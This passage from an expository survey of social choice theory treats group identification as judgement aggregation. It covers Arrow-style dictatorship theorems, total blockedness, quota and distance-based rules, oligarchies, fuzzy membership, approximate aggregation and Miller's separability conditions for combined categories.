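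For three alternatives, this is the same theorem as the one about groups. A yes to "Is x better than y?" corresponds to naming person 1, a yes to "Is y better than z?" to naming person 2, and a yes to "Is z better than x?" to naming person 3.

| Ranking, best first | x over y? | y over z? | z over x? | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | yes | yes | no | {1, 2} |
| x, z, y | yes | no | no | {1} |
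| y, x, z | no | yes | no | {2} |
| y, z, x | no | yes | yes | {2, 3} |
| z, x, y | yes | no | yes | {1, 3} |
| z, y, x | no | no | yes | {3} |

The six rankings correspond to the six admissible lists. The other two lists would give cycles. Three yeses would mean that x is better than y, y better than z and z better than x, and three noes would mean the reverse. So requiring society's preferences to form a ranking is the same as requiring the group to be neither universal nor empty. Independence becomes Arrow's condition that each pair be decided separately, consensus becomes his unanimity condition, and a dictator in one setting is also a dictator in the other.

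Filmus states Arrow's theorem for three candidates in exactly this form. Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, use the same translation, except that their third question is whether x is better than z. Their two forbidden combinations are therefore (no, no, yes) and (yes, yes, no), and reversing the third answer turns these into three noes and three yeses. They note that Arrow's original theorem also allows people to be indifferent between alternatives, which yes-or-no answers cannot express, so the translation matches the version for strict preferences.

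The profile on which majority rule fails is also a classic. Its lists {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} correspond to the rankings x, y, z; z, x, y; and y, z, x, which *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) gives as Condorcet's example. Majorities of two to one prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

The liberal rule's failure can be translated too. Person 1 alone decides between x and y, person 2 between y and z, and person 3 between z and x. In the profile where each person names only the next, person 1 prefers y to x, person 2 prefers z to y, and person 3 prefers x to z, so society's preferences again form a cycle. The name "liberal" no longer fits the rule in this version, because person 1 has no special connection with the choice between x and y. The proof of the dictatorship theorem likewise never uses the fact that some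 opinions are people's opinions of themselves.

*The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) uses the same translation to review recent work that presents Arrow's theorem as a generalisation of Condorcet's paradox. On this view, every non-dictatorial rule that meets Arrow's other conditions produces a cycle in some profile. For groups, this means that every non-dictatorial rule with consensus and independence selects nobody or everybody in some profile.

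Saporiti observes that combining lists and combining rankings are related but not the same, which is right when there are more than three candidates. Four people have 14 admissible lists, while four alternatives have 24 rankings and six pairs to compare, so each list matches only part of a ranking. Suppose the alternatives w, x, y and z are arranged in a ring, and we ask whether each is better than the next, ending with whether z is better than w. Any mixture of yeses and noes fits at least one ranking, while four yeses or four noes form a cycle. But the answers need not settle how w compares with y, or x with z.

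Both theorems are special cases of a more general result. Dokow and Holzman consider any number of yes-or-no questions and any set of admissible combinations of answers, a framework that Robert Wilson introduced in 1975 and Rubinstein and Fishburn developed. They determine exactly which sets of admissible combinations allow only dictatorships when society must answer each question separately and respect unanimous answers. Their main application is to judgement aggregation, where logic determines which combinations are admissible.

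## Membership as a case of judgement aggregation

Dokow and Holzman's framework covers any collection of yes-or-no questions, including group identification and the breach-of-contract case. We can therefore use it to find out which limits other than the proper-subset condition, such as a fixed number of members, leave only dictatorships.

### The agenda

For each candidate j, let aⱼ be the proposition "j is a member" and ¬aⱼ its negation. With k candidates, the agenda consists of these k pairs. A judge who lists the members accepts aⱼ for each candidate on the list and ¬aⱼ for each candidate left off, so a list of members is a complete judgement set. A profile still has one row for each judge and one column for each candidate, but the n judges and the k candidates need not be the same people.

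Any limit on the group connects these propositions. For example, if the group must not be empty, ¬a₁, …, ¬aₖ cannot all be true. List builds such limits into the logic rather than putting them to a vote, so a set of propositions that violates a limit counts as inconsistent. Contract law plays the same role in the breach-of-contract case.

Independence, consensus and anonymity mean the same as before. Symmetry makes sense only if each judge is also a candidate, because it renames people in both roles at once. Work on judgement aggregation often uses a different kind of equal treatment, *systematicity*, which requires the group's decision on a proposition to depend only on which judges accept it, and in the same way for every proposition. If the judges who accept a₁ in one profile are exactly those who accept ¬a₂ in another, the group must accept both propositions or neither. Systematicity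 combines independence, duality and neutrality between candidates.

The liberal rule satisfies independence, and it satisfies duality when nothing restricts the lists, but it is neither systematic nor anonymous. If only judge 1 accepts a₁, the group accepts it, but if only judge 1 accepts a₂, the group rejects it. Each person decides one proposition and its negation, and has no influence on the rest. Nehring and Puppe (2010), in *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation*, call a rule "locally dictatorial" if one individual decides some issue alone, and they regard such rules as rather degenerate. By this standard, the liberal rule has a local dictator for every issue. The general model doesn't connect a₁ with judge 1, so it cannot distinguish the liberal rule from one under which people decide about their neighbours. We need to know what the propositions are about to judge whether local dictatorship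 is a defect or a right.

### List and Pettit's theorem

The first impossibility theorem for judgement aggregation appeared in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, by List and Pettit (2002). It concerns agendas that contain at least two basic propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and the negations. If there are at least two judges, no rule that always produces a complete and consistent judgement set satisfies all three of these conditions:

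- *Universal domain*: the rule accepts every profile in which each judge's own judgement set is complete and consistent.
- *Anonymity*: it does not matter who holds which judgement set.
- *Systematicity*, as above.

We can prove this by counting. By anonymity and systematicity, the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on how many judges accept it. Suppose the number of judges is even, and half accept P while the other half reject it. P and its negation then have equal support, so the group accepts both or neither.

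If n is odd, let (n − 1)/2 judges accept both P and Q, one judge accept only P, one accept only Q, and the remaining (n − 3)/2 accept neither. P, Q and "not both" each have (n + 1)/2 supporters, so the group accepts all three or rejects all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction, and so is rejecting all three, because that means accepting that P is false, Q is false and both are true. With three judges, this is the profile from the breach-of-contract case. The argument does not rely on majority rule, so a two-thirds requirement or any other quota fails too.

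Without limits on the group, this theorem does not apply to membership because the propositions are unconnected. List notes in his review of the field that majority voting cannot produce inconsistent judgements in such cases. With an odd number of judges, it satisfies all of List and Pettit's conditions. With an even number, no rule does, because ties are possible, not because the candidates are connected.

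The theorem does apply to a group whose definition combines several requirements, as in the Delhi Act. Let P and Q be two requirements that a candidate must meet, and suppose that a panel judges P, Q and "P and Q". Dokow and Holzman show that if we require only independence and consensus, there must be a fixed set of judges such that the panel accepts each of the three propositions exactly when everyone in that set accepts it. If the set contains only one judge, that judge is a dictator, and if it contains several, any member can keep a candidate out by rejecting either requirement.

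### List's theorem on possible worlds

A committee that judges which of k states of the world are possible has the same agenda as one that judges which of k people are members, with "world j is possible" in place of "j is a member". List's version of the dictatorship theorem holds for two or more judges and three or more worlds, so it also covers a court of three that rules on forty applicants.

List finds the impossibility surprising because people usually blame such results on groups judging several connected propositions, whereas each committee member here accepts just one, namely that the actual world is among those on their list. But independence requires the committee to decide about each world separately. This splits the single proposition into k connected ones, so the usual difficulty returns.

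He derives the theorem from a general result in Dietrich and List's *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (2005). Whether an agenda leads to dictatorship depends on how its propositions are connected, and four definitions describe these connections.

- A set of propositions is *minimally inconsistent* if it is inconsistent but becomes consistent when any one proposition is removed.
- A proposition p *conditionally entails* q if p and the negation of q belong to the same minimally inconsistent set (and q is not itself the negation of p). Anyone who accepts p and the rest of that set must then accept q.
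- An agenda is *totally blocked* if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition to every other, including its own negation.
- An agenda meets the *even-negation condition* if some minimally inconsistent set becomes consistent when we negate an even number of its propositions, at least two.

If an agenda is totally blocked and meets the even-negation condition, only dictatorships satisfy universal domain, consensus and independence while always giving a complete and consistent result.

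With three candidates and the proper-subset condition, the minimally inconsistent sets are {a₁, a₂, a₃}, {¬a₁, ¬a₂, ¬a₃} and the three trivial pairs. Suppose we know that 3 belongs. If 1 belongs too, then 2 does not, since the group cannot include everybody, so a₁ conditionally entails ¬a₂. Now suppose we know that 1 does not belong. If 2 does not belong either, then 3 must, so ¬a₂ conditionally entails a₃. Continuing in this way gives

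a₁ → ¬a₂ → a₃ → ¬a₁ → a₂ → ¬a₃ → a₁.

This loop passes through all six propositions, so the agenda is totally blocked. With more candidates, any three of them form such a loop under suitable assumptions about the others, and any two propositions lie on a common loop.

The even-negation condition holds too. Negating a₁ and a₂ in the set {a₁, …, aₖ} gives the group of everyone except 1 and 2, which is admissible as long as there are at least three candidates.

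With two candidates, both conditions fail. The entailments form two separate loops, a₁ → ¬a₂ → a₁ and ¬a₁ → a₂ → ¬a₁, so no chain leads from a₁ to its own negation. Negating both propositions in {a₁, a₂} gives an empty group, which is also inadmissible. The judges only have to choose between 1 and 2, which an odd number of them can do by majority.

### What each condition does

The direct proof of the dictatorship theorem also used a chain that went round three candidates. The general theorem shows which features of the agenda the argument needs.

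Suppose 1 gets in when exactly the judges in some coalition C name 1. Let the judges in C name everyone except 2, and let the other judges name everyone except 1. All the other candidates are in by consensus, and 1 is in because of C. Candidate 2 must therefore be out, although only the judges in C rejected 2. So C's votes can also keep 2 out. Continuing around the loop shows that C can get anyone in or keep anyone out when all the other judges disagree. Dietrich and List thus prove that total blockedness turns independence into systematicity, strengthening an earlier lemma by Nehring and Puppe.

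This step rules out self-identification. Independence alone allows a separate method for each candidate, so one person can decide about candidate 1 and another about candidate 2. When the agenda is totally blocked, the same method must apply to every candidate. Majority rule is systematic, so this step does not rule it out, but it fails because some minimally inconsistent set has three members. Any two majorities share a judge, but three majorities may have no judge in common, so a majority can support each of the three propositions although no judge accepts them all.

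The even-negation condition guarantees that a prevailing coalition still prevails when it gains members. Let C be a coalition that prevails as above, and let D be a larger coalition containing it. The judges in C name everyone except 2, those in D but not in C name everyone except 1 and 2, and the rest name everyone except 1. Again 1 is in and 2 must be out. Exactly the judges in D rejected 2, so D prevails as well. This argument requires that a list omitting both 1 and 2 be admissible.

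Such a list may not be admissible if, for example, a committee must have an odd number of members to avoid tied votes. With three candidates, the admissible lists are {1}, {2}, {3} and {1, 2, 3}. This agenda is totally blocked, but an odd number of judges can use the *parity rule*, which admits every candidate with an odd number of votes. Each judge lists an odd number of names, so the total number of votes is odd, and the number of candidates with an odd number of votes must therefore be odd. The rule satisfies consensus and independence and has no dictator, but a candidate can lose their place by gaining a vote.

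Dokow and Holzman prove that when an agenda is totally blocked but fails the even-negation condition, the only rules left are parity rules applied to a fixed panel with an odd number of judges. A panel of one is a dictatorship. They describe this exception as narrow and unattractive, and a committee seems unlikely to accept a rule under which additional support can count against a candidate, so it makes little practical difference whether a theorem assumes monotonicity.

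Nehring and Puppe, who assume monotonicity, introduced total blockedness in a 2002 manuscript on voting methods that reward honesty. They proved that an agenda is totally blocked exactly when all monotone rules with consensus and independence are dictatorial. Dokow and Holzman dropped monotonicity and added a condition from linear algebra equivalent to the even-negation condition. They showed that total blockedness and this added condition are together necessary and sufficient for dictatorship. Dietrich and List independently proved that they are sufficient.

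Dokow and Holzman also found a mistake in Rubinstein and Fishburn's *Algebraic aggregation theory*, the paper from which Kasher and Rubinstein took their dictatorship theorem. One of the paper's two conditions for dictatorship does not exclude the agendas on which parity rules work, so that result is not valid as stated. Saporiti's proof and List's derivation establish the dictatorship theorem for groups without relying on it.

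### Counting votes against a limit

With three judges (n) and three candidates (k), List's two limits on a single quota q already conflict. Only a quota of 1 prevents an empty group (q < n/k + 1 = 2), and only a quota of 3 prevents a group that includes every candidate (q > n(k − 1)/k = 2). Majority rule has a quota of 2, so it can produce either.

Nehring and Puppe's *intersection property* explains these numbers and extends them to quotas that differ between candidates. A rule has this property if, whenever we pick a coalition large enough to get each proposition in a minimally inconsistent set accepted, the coalitions picked share at least one judge. A monotone rule with consensus and independence always gives an admissible result exactly when it has the intersection property.

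If a proposition needs q votes and the group accepts it, at most n − q of the n judges reject it. If these maximums add up to less than n over a minimally inconsistent set of propositions, the group cannot accept the whole set, because some judge would then have accepted every proposition in it, and judges are consistent. If the sum is n or more, each judge can reject just one proposition in the set without any proposition exceeding its maximum, and the group may then accept all of them.

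Now let candidate j need qⱼ votes to get in. Keeping j out then takes n − qⱼ + 1 votes, so up to qⱼ − 1 judges may have named a candidate who stays out. It follows that:

- the group always has a member exactly when the numbers qⱼ − 1, added up over all candidates, come to less than n
- the group always leaves somebody out exactly when the numbers n − qⱼ, added up over all candidates, come to less than n.

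For each candidate, the two numbers add up to n − 1, so over all k candidates they add up to k(n − 1). Both conditions hold only if this total is at most 2(n − 1). With at least two judges, this requires that there be at most two candidates, so unequal quotas do not help with three or more candidates either.

Each condition is easy to meet on its own, but the quotas it allows are often extreme. With 100 judges and three candidates, setting every quota at 34 ensures that the group has a member. Quotas of 51 and 50 for two of the candidates also work, but the third must then need only one vote. With 1,000 judges and ten candidates, a quota that is the same for every candidate can be no higher than 100. If everyone is both a judge and a candidate, that quota has to be 1, however large the society.

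These limits protect against the worst case, in which votes spread evenly over the candidates. A society that expects its members to broadly agree might prefer a higher quota and accept a small risk of an empty group.

### Comparing limits

The same methods apply to other limits on the group. The table assumes at least three candidates. A "yes" to candidate j is the proposition aⱼ, and a "no" is its negation. The table omits the trivial contradictions between a proposition and its negation.

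| Limit on the group | Minimally inconsistent sets | Totally blocked? | Rules with consensus and independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | no | many, including self-identification and majority rule |
| At least one member | all k noes | no | the inclusive rule, among others |
| Not everyone | all k yeses | no | unanimity, among others |
| At most one member | any two yeses | no | majority rule, among others |
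| At least one member, but not everyone | all k yeses; all k noes | yes | dictatorships only |
| Exactly m members (0 < m < k) | any m + 1 yeses; any k − m + 1 noes | yes | dictatorships only |
| An odd number of members | any k answers with an even number of yeses | yes, but the even-negation condition fails | parity rules only |

Self-identification appears only in the first row because it is incompatible with every limit that leaves each person's own status open. Suppose a limit does not allow the group to be some set of people, S, but each person appears on some admissible lists and not on others. Let everyone in S submit an admissible list that includes themselves, and let everyone else submit one that leaves themselves out. Under self-identification the group is then S, which the limit rules out. So if each person's status is open, a society that wants people to decide for themselves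 must allow every possible group.

If the only limit is that the group must have a member, learning that some candidates are out can show that another is in, but learning that candidates are in never shows that anyone is out. No chain of entailments can therefore return to its starting point. In such cases there is a list that can serve as a default, which Nehring and Puppe call a *median point*. The group departs from the default on a candidate only if all the judges do. If the group must not be empty, the default is that everybody belongs, which gives the inclusive rule. If it must not include everybody, the default is that nobody belongs, which gives unanimity.

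Nehring and Puppe prove that an agenda has a median point exactly when there are monotone rules with consensus and independence that treat all judges alike, whatever their number. One of their examples is a regulation that a committee must appoint at least as many women as men. The default is to appoint all the women and none of the men. A woman is appointed if anyone names her, and a man only if everyone does. Any one list includes all the appointed men and, because it complies with the regulation, at least as many women. Those women are all appointed, so the outcome complies too. But the rule treats men and women so unequally that few committees would want it.

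The limits "at most one member" and "exactly one member" have very different consequences. Suppose a village agrees that it has at most one rightful chief, so that each villager names one candidate or none. Majority rule then never selects two chiefs, because two majorities would overlap and somebody in the overlap would have named two. More generally, if each voter names at most m candidates, a rule that requires support from more than m/(m + 1) of the voters never selects more than m members. For m = 2, this threshold is two thirds.

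If the village instead agrees that it has exactly one rightful chief, only a dictatorship satisfies consensus and independence, because the entailments now run in both directions. If somebody else is the chief, a given candidate is not, and if nobody else is, that candidate must be. Majority rule can leave the village without a chief, which is acceptable if the village has agreed on at most one chief but not if it has agreed on exactly one.

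The same reasoning covers any fixed number of members between 1 and k − 1. Nehring and Puppe show that the agenda is also totally blocked under any minimum above zero combined with any maximum below k, so allowing a range of sizes does not avoid dictatorship. The even-negation condition holds in these cases too, so even non-monotone rules must be dictatorial. Samet and Schmeidler had already shown that no rule with independence and symmetry can fill a fixed number of seats. By the general theorem, dropping symmetry allows only dictatorial rules. Filmus determines all the independent rules, with or without consensus, for every restriction that depends only on the number of members.

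A limit on only some of the candidates can lead to a partial dictatorship. Nehring and Puppe consider the case where at least one candidate must belong and a particular subgroup can have only a certain number of members. For example, a club might need at least one member and accept at most ten of its thirty foreign applicants, but any number of local applicants. Chains of entailment connect all the propositions about foreigners, so one judge has to decide about all of them. Admitting a local applicant entails nothing about the other candidates, so the club can use a different method for local applicants, such as admitting anyone whom at least one judge names.

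### Which questions should the judges answer separately?

All these results assume that the judges decide candidate by candidate. Nehring and Puppe stress that the existence of independent rules depends on both the set of admissible results and the yes-or-no questions to which independence applies. In one of their examples, people rank alternatives, with ties allowed. Only dictatorships are possible if each question compares two alternatives, but majority voting works if each question is whether a given set of alternatives forms the lower end of the ranking. Nehring and Puppe leave it to the reader to decide whether this solves Arrow's problem.

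A similar change is possible for groups. With three candidates and the proper-subset condition, we can arrange the six admissible lists in a row, for example {1}, {1, 2}, {2}, {2, 3}, {3}, {1, 3}. For each gap in the row, the judges vote on whether the correct list is to its left or its right. With an odd number of judges, the majority answers always identify the median judge's list. Because a judge submitted this list, it is admissible, and it includes everyone whom all the judges name and nobody whom they all leave out. No judge is a dictator, and the majority answer to each question depends only on the judges' answers to that question.

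However, the order of the row is arbitrary and affects the result. Suppose the three lists are {1}, {2} and {3}. The median list is {2}, but if we swap {2} and {3} in the row, it becomes {3}. The method also violates independence in its usual sense. Suppose two judges name only 1 and the third names only 2. The median list in the original row is {1}. If one of the first two judges adds 3 to their list, the median becomes {2}, although nobody has changed their opinion of 1 or 2.

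Anyone who requires independence for membership therefore has to explain why "Is 1 a member?" is the right kind of question to decide separately. This is easy for a court that hears one applicant at a time and should not reject someone because of what it thinks of another applicant. It is harder for a committee with a fixed number of seats, because its members have to compare the candidates.

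## Ways out of the impossibility and what each gives up

With three or more candidates, a society that wants no dictator must give up one of the theorem's other conditions. For List, the main point of such a theorem is to force this choice.

Giving up consensus adds only reversed dictatorships and rules that settle some people's membership in advance, as Filmus showed. *Classification Aggregation without Unanimity* (2023) had already shown that non-degeneracy excludes the second kind of rule.

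### Accepting an empty or universal group

If the group may be empty or include everybody, self-identification, majority rule and the other consent rules become available again. How much harm an empty or all-inclusive group does depends on what membership is for. If nobody qualifies for a tax exemption, the treasury loses nothing. But if the law lets only Sikhs run Sikh temples, the temples have no guardians when nobody counts as a Sikh, and the law doesn't settle who may run them when everybody does.

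A legislature can have a public trustee look after the temples whenever the group is empty or universal. This protects the property without deciding who belongs. The law could instead count the previous custodians as the members in those cases. The group would then always be admissible, but whether a custodian belonged would depend on whether anyone else had qualified, which violates independence.

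### Deciding about the candidates together

List considers giving up independence the most convincing way out. Kasher and Rubinstein's rule gives it up by selecting the people with the most votes, but this departs a long way from majority rule. If one candidate has 100 votes out of 100, the rule excludes another who has 99.

The *distance-based rule*, which List adapts from Pigozzi's work on judgement aggregation, chooses the admissible group that agrees with the most entries in the profile. A candidate with v votes from n judges contributes v agreements if they are in the group and n − v if they are out. With an odd number of judges, the total is therefore highest when the group contains exactly the candidates with a majority. The rule chooses that group whenever it is admissible. If nobody has a majority, it admits only the candidate with the most votes, and if everybody has one, it leaves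 out only the candidate with the fewest.

When persons 1, 2 and 3 name {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, the profile on which majority rule fails, the distance-based rule compares the six admissible groups:

| Group | Agreements with {1, 2} | With {1, 3} | With {2, 3} | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| {2} | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| {3} | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| {1, 2} | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
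| {2, 3} | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The three two-member groups tie, so the rule needs a way to choose among them. In this case, it can fairly use people's opinions of themselves. Persons 1 and 3 claim to belong and person 2 does not, so the society can select {1, 3}.

This doesn't always work. Suppose the same three lists come from different people, so that 1 names {1, 2}, 2 names {2, 3} and 3 names {3, 1}. Everyone names themselves and the next person in a circle. If we rename 1 as 2, 2 as 3 and 3 as 1, the table stays the same. A symmetric rule must therefore give all three the same status, so the group includes either everyone or nobody.

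For three people, the distance-based rule produces a tie in 12 of the 216 profiles, the same 12 in which majority rule gives an empty or universal group. In six of them, one person's view of their own membership differs from the other two people's views of theirs, and this difference breaks the tie as described above. The other six are circular, and no symmetric rule can select an admissible group in them, so the society has to favour someone by name or draw lots.

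The distance-based rule satisfies consensus, but it violates independence even where ties are not a problem. In the profile from the table, the rule selects {1, 3}. If person 1 stops listing themselves, candidate 1 has only one vote and the majority result is {2, 3}, which is admissible. Person 2 is now a member, although nobody has changed their opinion of 2. Person 1, who thinks that 2 belongs, can therefore get 2 into the group by misreporting their opinion of themselves. List calls a rule manipulable if somebody can change the result on some question to the one they favour by submitting insincere judgements, and reports a theorem that only rules with independence and monotonicity avoid this.

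A court that hears applicants one after another may find a *sequential priority rule* more natural. It takes a majority vote on each applicant in turn, unless earlier decisions already settle the case. Under the proper-subset condition, earlier decisions can settle only the last applicant's case, and only if all the others received the same verdict. With the lists {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, the court admits 1, then 2, and must turn away 3, although each has two votes.

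The rule can even reject an applicant whom every judge names. Suppose three judges hear four applicants. All the judges name applicant 4, but each leaves out a different one of the other three. Majorities admit 1, 2 and 3, so the court has to reject 4. The distance-based rule would leave out one of the other three instead. List notes that dependence on the order can be desirable when some propositions come before others, as constitutional questions come before ordinary law. Applicants for membership usually have no such order.

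### When opinions are similar enough

The theorem requires a rule to work for every possible profile. If some profiles never occur, ordinary rules may work. List points out that if there is always somebody whom everyone names, unanimity gives an admissible group. The group contains that person, and it is not universal because each individual's list leaves somebody out. Similarly, the inclusive rule works if there is always somebody whom nobody names.

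List thinks the first condition is reasonable when judgements represent knowledge. Suppose a group has at least one true member, and each official strikes a name off their list only with proof that the person doesn't belong. Every true member then remains on every list. Unanimity is also the best rule here, because it removes everyone whom at least one official has shown to be a non-member. If officials can be mistaken, or strike off names out of hostility, there is no guarantee that anyone will be on every list. In a large society, there could easily be no such person even when people almost always agree, as the calculation for Kasher's rule showed.

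Majority rule works under a different condition, which List calls *unidimensional alignment*. This condition holds when we can line up the judges from left to right so that, for each candidate, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. With an odd number of judges, the majority result is then the middle judge's list, which is admissible.

Judges line up in this way if they differ only in how strict they are. For example, the strictest might accept only people born into the group, the next might add those who converted before a recognised court, and the most lenient might add everyone who converted. Judges who apply different tests may not line up. Suppose one judge goes by descent, another by religious practice and a third by residence, and each of three applicants fails a different test and passes the other two. The judges' lists are then {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2,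 3}. These judges can't line up, because each is the only one to reject some applicant and so would have to stand at an end of the line, where there is room for only two of them.

Majority rule also works if two people are rivals for a single position and every judge names exactly one of them. With an odd number of judges, exactly one of the two gets a majority, whatever the judges think of everyone else.

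List mentions the suggestion that discussion can bring people's judgements into such a pattern. Whether it does is an empirical question, and a society that relies on discussion still needs a way to decide cases where the pattern fails.

### Leaving some cases undecided

So far, the group has had to decide on every candidate, but courts and expert panels sometimes prefer to leave a case open. Suppose a group may do this, but must still accept whatever follows from its other decisions. For example, if there are three candidates and the group has admitted 1 and 2, it must reject 3, since it cannot include everybody.

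Dietrich and List (2008), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, prove that allowing undecided cases only widens the possible rules from dictatorships to *oligarchies*. An oligarchy has a fixed group of people, the oligarchs. A candidate is in if all the oligarchs count them in, out if all count them out, and otherwise undecided, so each oligarch can veto any decision. Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations with abstentions*, likewise find that the conditions that lead to dictatorship without abstentions lead to oligarchy with them.

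Oligarchies meet the requirement because each oligarch's list meets it. If all the oligarchs admit 1 and 2, they must all reject 3, so the group rejects 3 too.

An oligarchy doesn't have to exclude anyone, because every member of the society can be an oligarch. But the more oligarchs there are, the fewer cases they decide. In the five-person example from the first section, everyone agrees only about A, so the other four cases remain open. If ten oligarchs each independently have a 90% chance of accepting a particular candidate, they all agree, and so reach a decision, only about 35% of the time.

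One could also drop the demand that the group accept what follows from its decisions, and require only that it never contradict itself. List shows that the group can then use a supermajority rule, which accepts a proposition if enough judges support it and leaves it open otherwise. Under the proper-subset condition with k candidates, a proposition needs more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. With 100 judges and three candidates, it takes at least 67 votes to admit someone and at least 67 to reject them.

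The group may then fail to draw an obvious conclusion. Suppose each of the 100 judges names two of the three candidates, who receive 67, 67 and 66 votes. The group admits the first two and agrees that somebody doesn't belong, but leaves open whether the third belongs.

The required supermajority also grows with the number of candidates. When a society decides about its own n members, everyone is both a judge and a candidate, and the required share is more than (n − 1)/n of the n votes, which is all of them. Everyone therefore has a veto, even under the weaker requirement.

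Whether leaving a case undecided helps in practice depends on what happens in the meantime. A panel of astronomers can wait for better data, but an immigration officer has to let the applicant in or not. If undecided applicants are kept out, the group may again be empty in practice.

### Degrees of membership

Some groups have no sharp boundary, so a rule could let people belong to a degree. In *Fuzzy Group Identification Problems*, Fioravanti and Tohmé (2019) let each person give every candidate a number from 0 to 1, and the rule combines these into one such number per candidate. They build on a 2017 paper by Alcantud and de Andrés Calle, which introduced this kind of rule and presented ways around the dictatorship theorem. According to Fioravanti and Tohmé, Cho and Park allow fractional opinions when there are several groups.

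In this setting, consensus means that a candidate's degree of membership lies between the lowest and highest that anyone gave them. Averaging everyone's numbers satisfies consensus and independence, and no judge is a dictator. If nobody gives every candidate 1 or every candidate 0, the averages cannot all be 1 or all be 0. In the circular profile where every symmetric rule failed, averaging gives each person a degree of 2/3, so it treats everyone alike.

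The difficulty returns when somebody has to act on these degrees. Suppose everyone with a degree of at least 0.5 gets a passport. In the circular profile, everyone gets one. Fioravanti and Tohmé show that if somebody must reach the cut-off and somebody must fall below it, dictatorship comes back. The reason is simple when the opinions are plain 0s and 1s. A graded rule together with a cut-off is then just an ordinary membership rule, so the original theorem applies. (The definition in the paper lets the second person sit exactly at the cut-off. This would allow a rule that gives every disputed candidate exactly 0.5, but the proof assumes that somebody falls below.)

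Degrees of membership therefore help when a society can divide what it is distributing. It could share the income from common land in proportion to people's degrees, but it must either grant or refuse a passport.

The society can turn the averages into a definite group by drawing one judge at random and adopting that judge's list. The group is always admissible, and each candidate's chance of getting in equals the share of judges who named them, so it depends only on opinions about that candidate. The lottery treats all the judges alike, and nobody gains by misreporting their opinions. But after the draw, one person's list decides everything. People might accept this for handing out a few places on a course, but they are unlikely to accept it for deciding nationality.

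### Rules that almost always work

Majority rule produces an empty or universal group only in some profiles, which suggests looking for an independent rule that fails too rarely to matter. To measure how often a rule fails, researchers usually assume that each judge's list is an independent random draw. If all admissible lists are equally likely and there are three candidates, majority rule fails 5.6% of the time with three judges and about 8.8% with a very large odd number. These are also the chances of a Condorcet cycle for three alternatives.

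The distance-based rule differs from majority rule, which is independent, only in profiles where majority rule gives an inadmissible group, and such profiles are rare.

Nehama (2010), in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation*, studied rules that are almost consistent and almost independent. For agendas such as the one in the breach-of-contract case, he proved that such rules must be close to rules that meet both conditions exactly. His result weakens as the number of judges grows, because the failure rate it allows shrinks with the square of that number. With ten times as many judges, the rate must be 100 times lower. Nehama lists membership among the agendas outside the class he studied.

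In *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (2019), Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues removed the dependence on the number of judges for conclusions that require two premises. They showed that if one independent rule decides both premises and the conclusion, and is almost always consistent, it must be close to an oligarchy or to a rule that always gives the same answer. In *Approximate Polymorphisms* (2021), Chase, Filmus and colleagues extended this work to conclusions that depend on the premises in other ways. Alekseev and Filmus then covered any set of admissible yes-or-no answers in *Approximate polymorphisms of predicates* (2025).

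Filmus (2026), in *Classification aggregation*, works out what the result means for groups that are neither empty nor universal. For a fixed number of candidates, at least three, an independent rule that fails rarely enough must nearly always follow one judge, nearly always do the opposite of one judge, or nearly always give some candidates the same answer whatever the judges think. How rare the failures must be does not depend on the number of judges.

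A rule can satisfy consensus and still give nearly fixed answers. In an example from Filmus, the two-category version admits candidate 1 unless everyone rejects them, and rejects every other candidate unless everyone names them. This rule satisfies consensus and independence and has no dictator. With ten judges and equally likely lists, it produces an empty group only about 0.1% of the time and never a group containing everyone, but only because each candidate's result is fixed in advance unless the judges unanimously oppose it.

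The result is less discouraging for a society whose members are all candidates. If all admissible lists are equally likely, the failure rate of self-identification halves with each additional person and is about two in a billion for thirty people, yet self-identification is far from a dictatorship and none of its answers are fixed. The permitted failure rate therefore has to depend on the number of candidates. The theorem is a more serious obstacle when a large electorate decides about a few candidates.

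Nehama assumes that judges' lists are random draws from all possible lists, which he acknowledges is unrealistic. Filmus allows any distribution that gives every admissible list some chance, although judges must still draw their lists independently. Suppose that, with three candidates and 101 judges, each judge has a 90% chance of naming candidate 1 and a 90% chance of leaving out candidate 3. Majority rule then practically never fails, which is compatible with Filmus's theorem because the rule almost always includes candidate 1 and leaves out candidate 3. These answers are nearly fixed because the judges agree, and they would change if the judges changed their minds.

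## Several groups at once: combined categories, partitions and censuses

The rules so far determine who belongs to a single group, but problems often involve several groups at once. Some people are both officers and gentlemen, a census offers a list of ethnic groups, and a planner may want to divide a city into communities without naming them in advance. A rule that gives sensible results for each group separately can still produce results that do not fit together.

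### Officers and gentlemen

Suppose a regiment wants a list of people who are both officers and gentlemen. It can ask everyone to name the people who are both, or it can ask separately who is an officer and who is a gentleman and keep the names that appear on both lists. Miller (2006), in *Separation of Decisions in Group Identification*, looks for rules that produce the same list either way. He also considers categories joined by "or", such as Iberian, meaning Spanish or Portuguese. One can ask who is Iberian, or ask who is Spanish and who is Portuguese and merge the two lists.

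Let P and Q be the profiles of opinions about two groups. Miller assumes that judges are consistent, so a judge puts someone in the combined category "both" exactly when that judge puts them in each group. P ∧ Q denotes the profile for "both", which has a 1 wherever P and Q both do. P ∨ Q denotes the profile with a 1 wherever at least one of them does.

- *Meet separability*: f(P ∧ Q) = f(P) ∩ f(Q).
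- *Join separability*: f(P ∨ Q) = f(P) ∪ f(Q).

Majority rule has neither property. Suppose one judge counts Tom as an officer and a gentleman, another only as an officer, and a third only as a gentleman. Majorities accept him as an officer and as a gentleman, but only one judge accepts him as both, which is the discursive dilemma again. Join separability fails when one judge thinks Tom is Spanish, another thinks he is Portuguese, and the third thinks he is neither. By majority, Tom is then Iberian but neither Spanish nor Portuguese.

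Whoever writes the ballot can therefore influence the result. Miller imagines an economics department that votes on seminar speakers. The chair can put all the invitations to one vote or hold a separate vote for each field, and the other professors want a rule that gives the same result either way.

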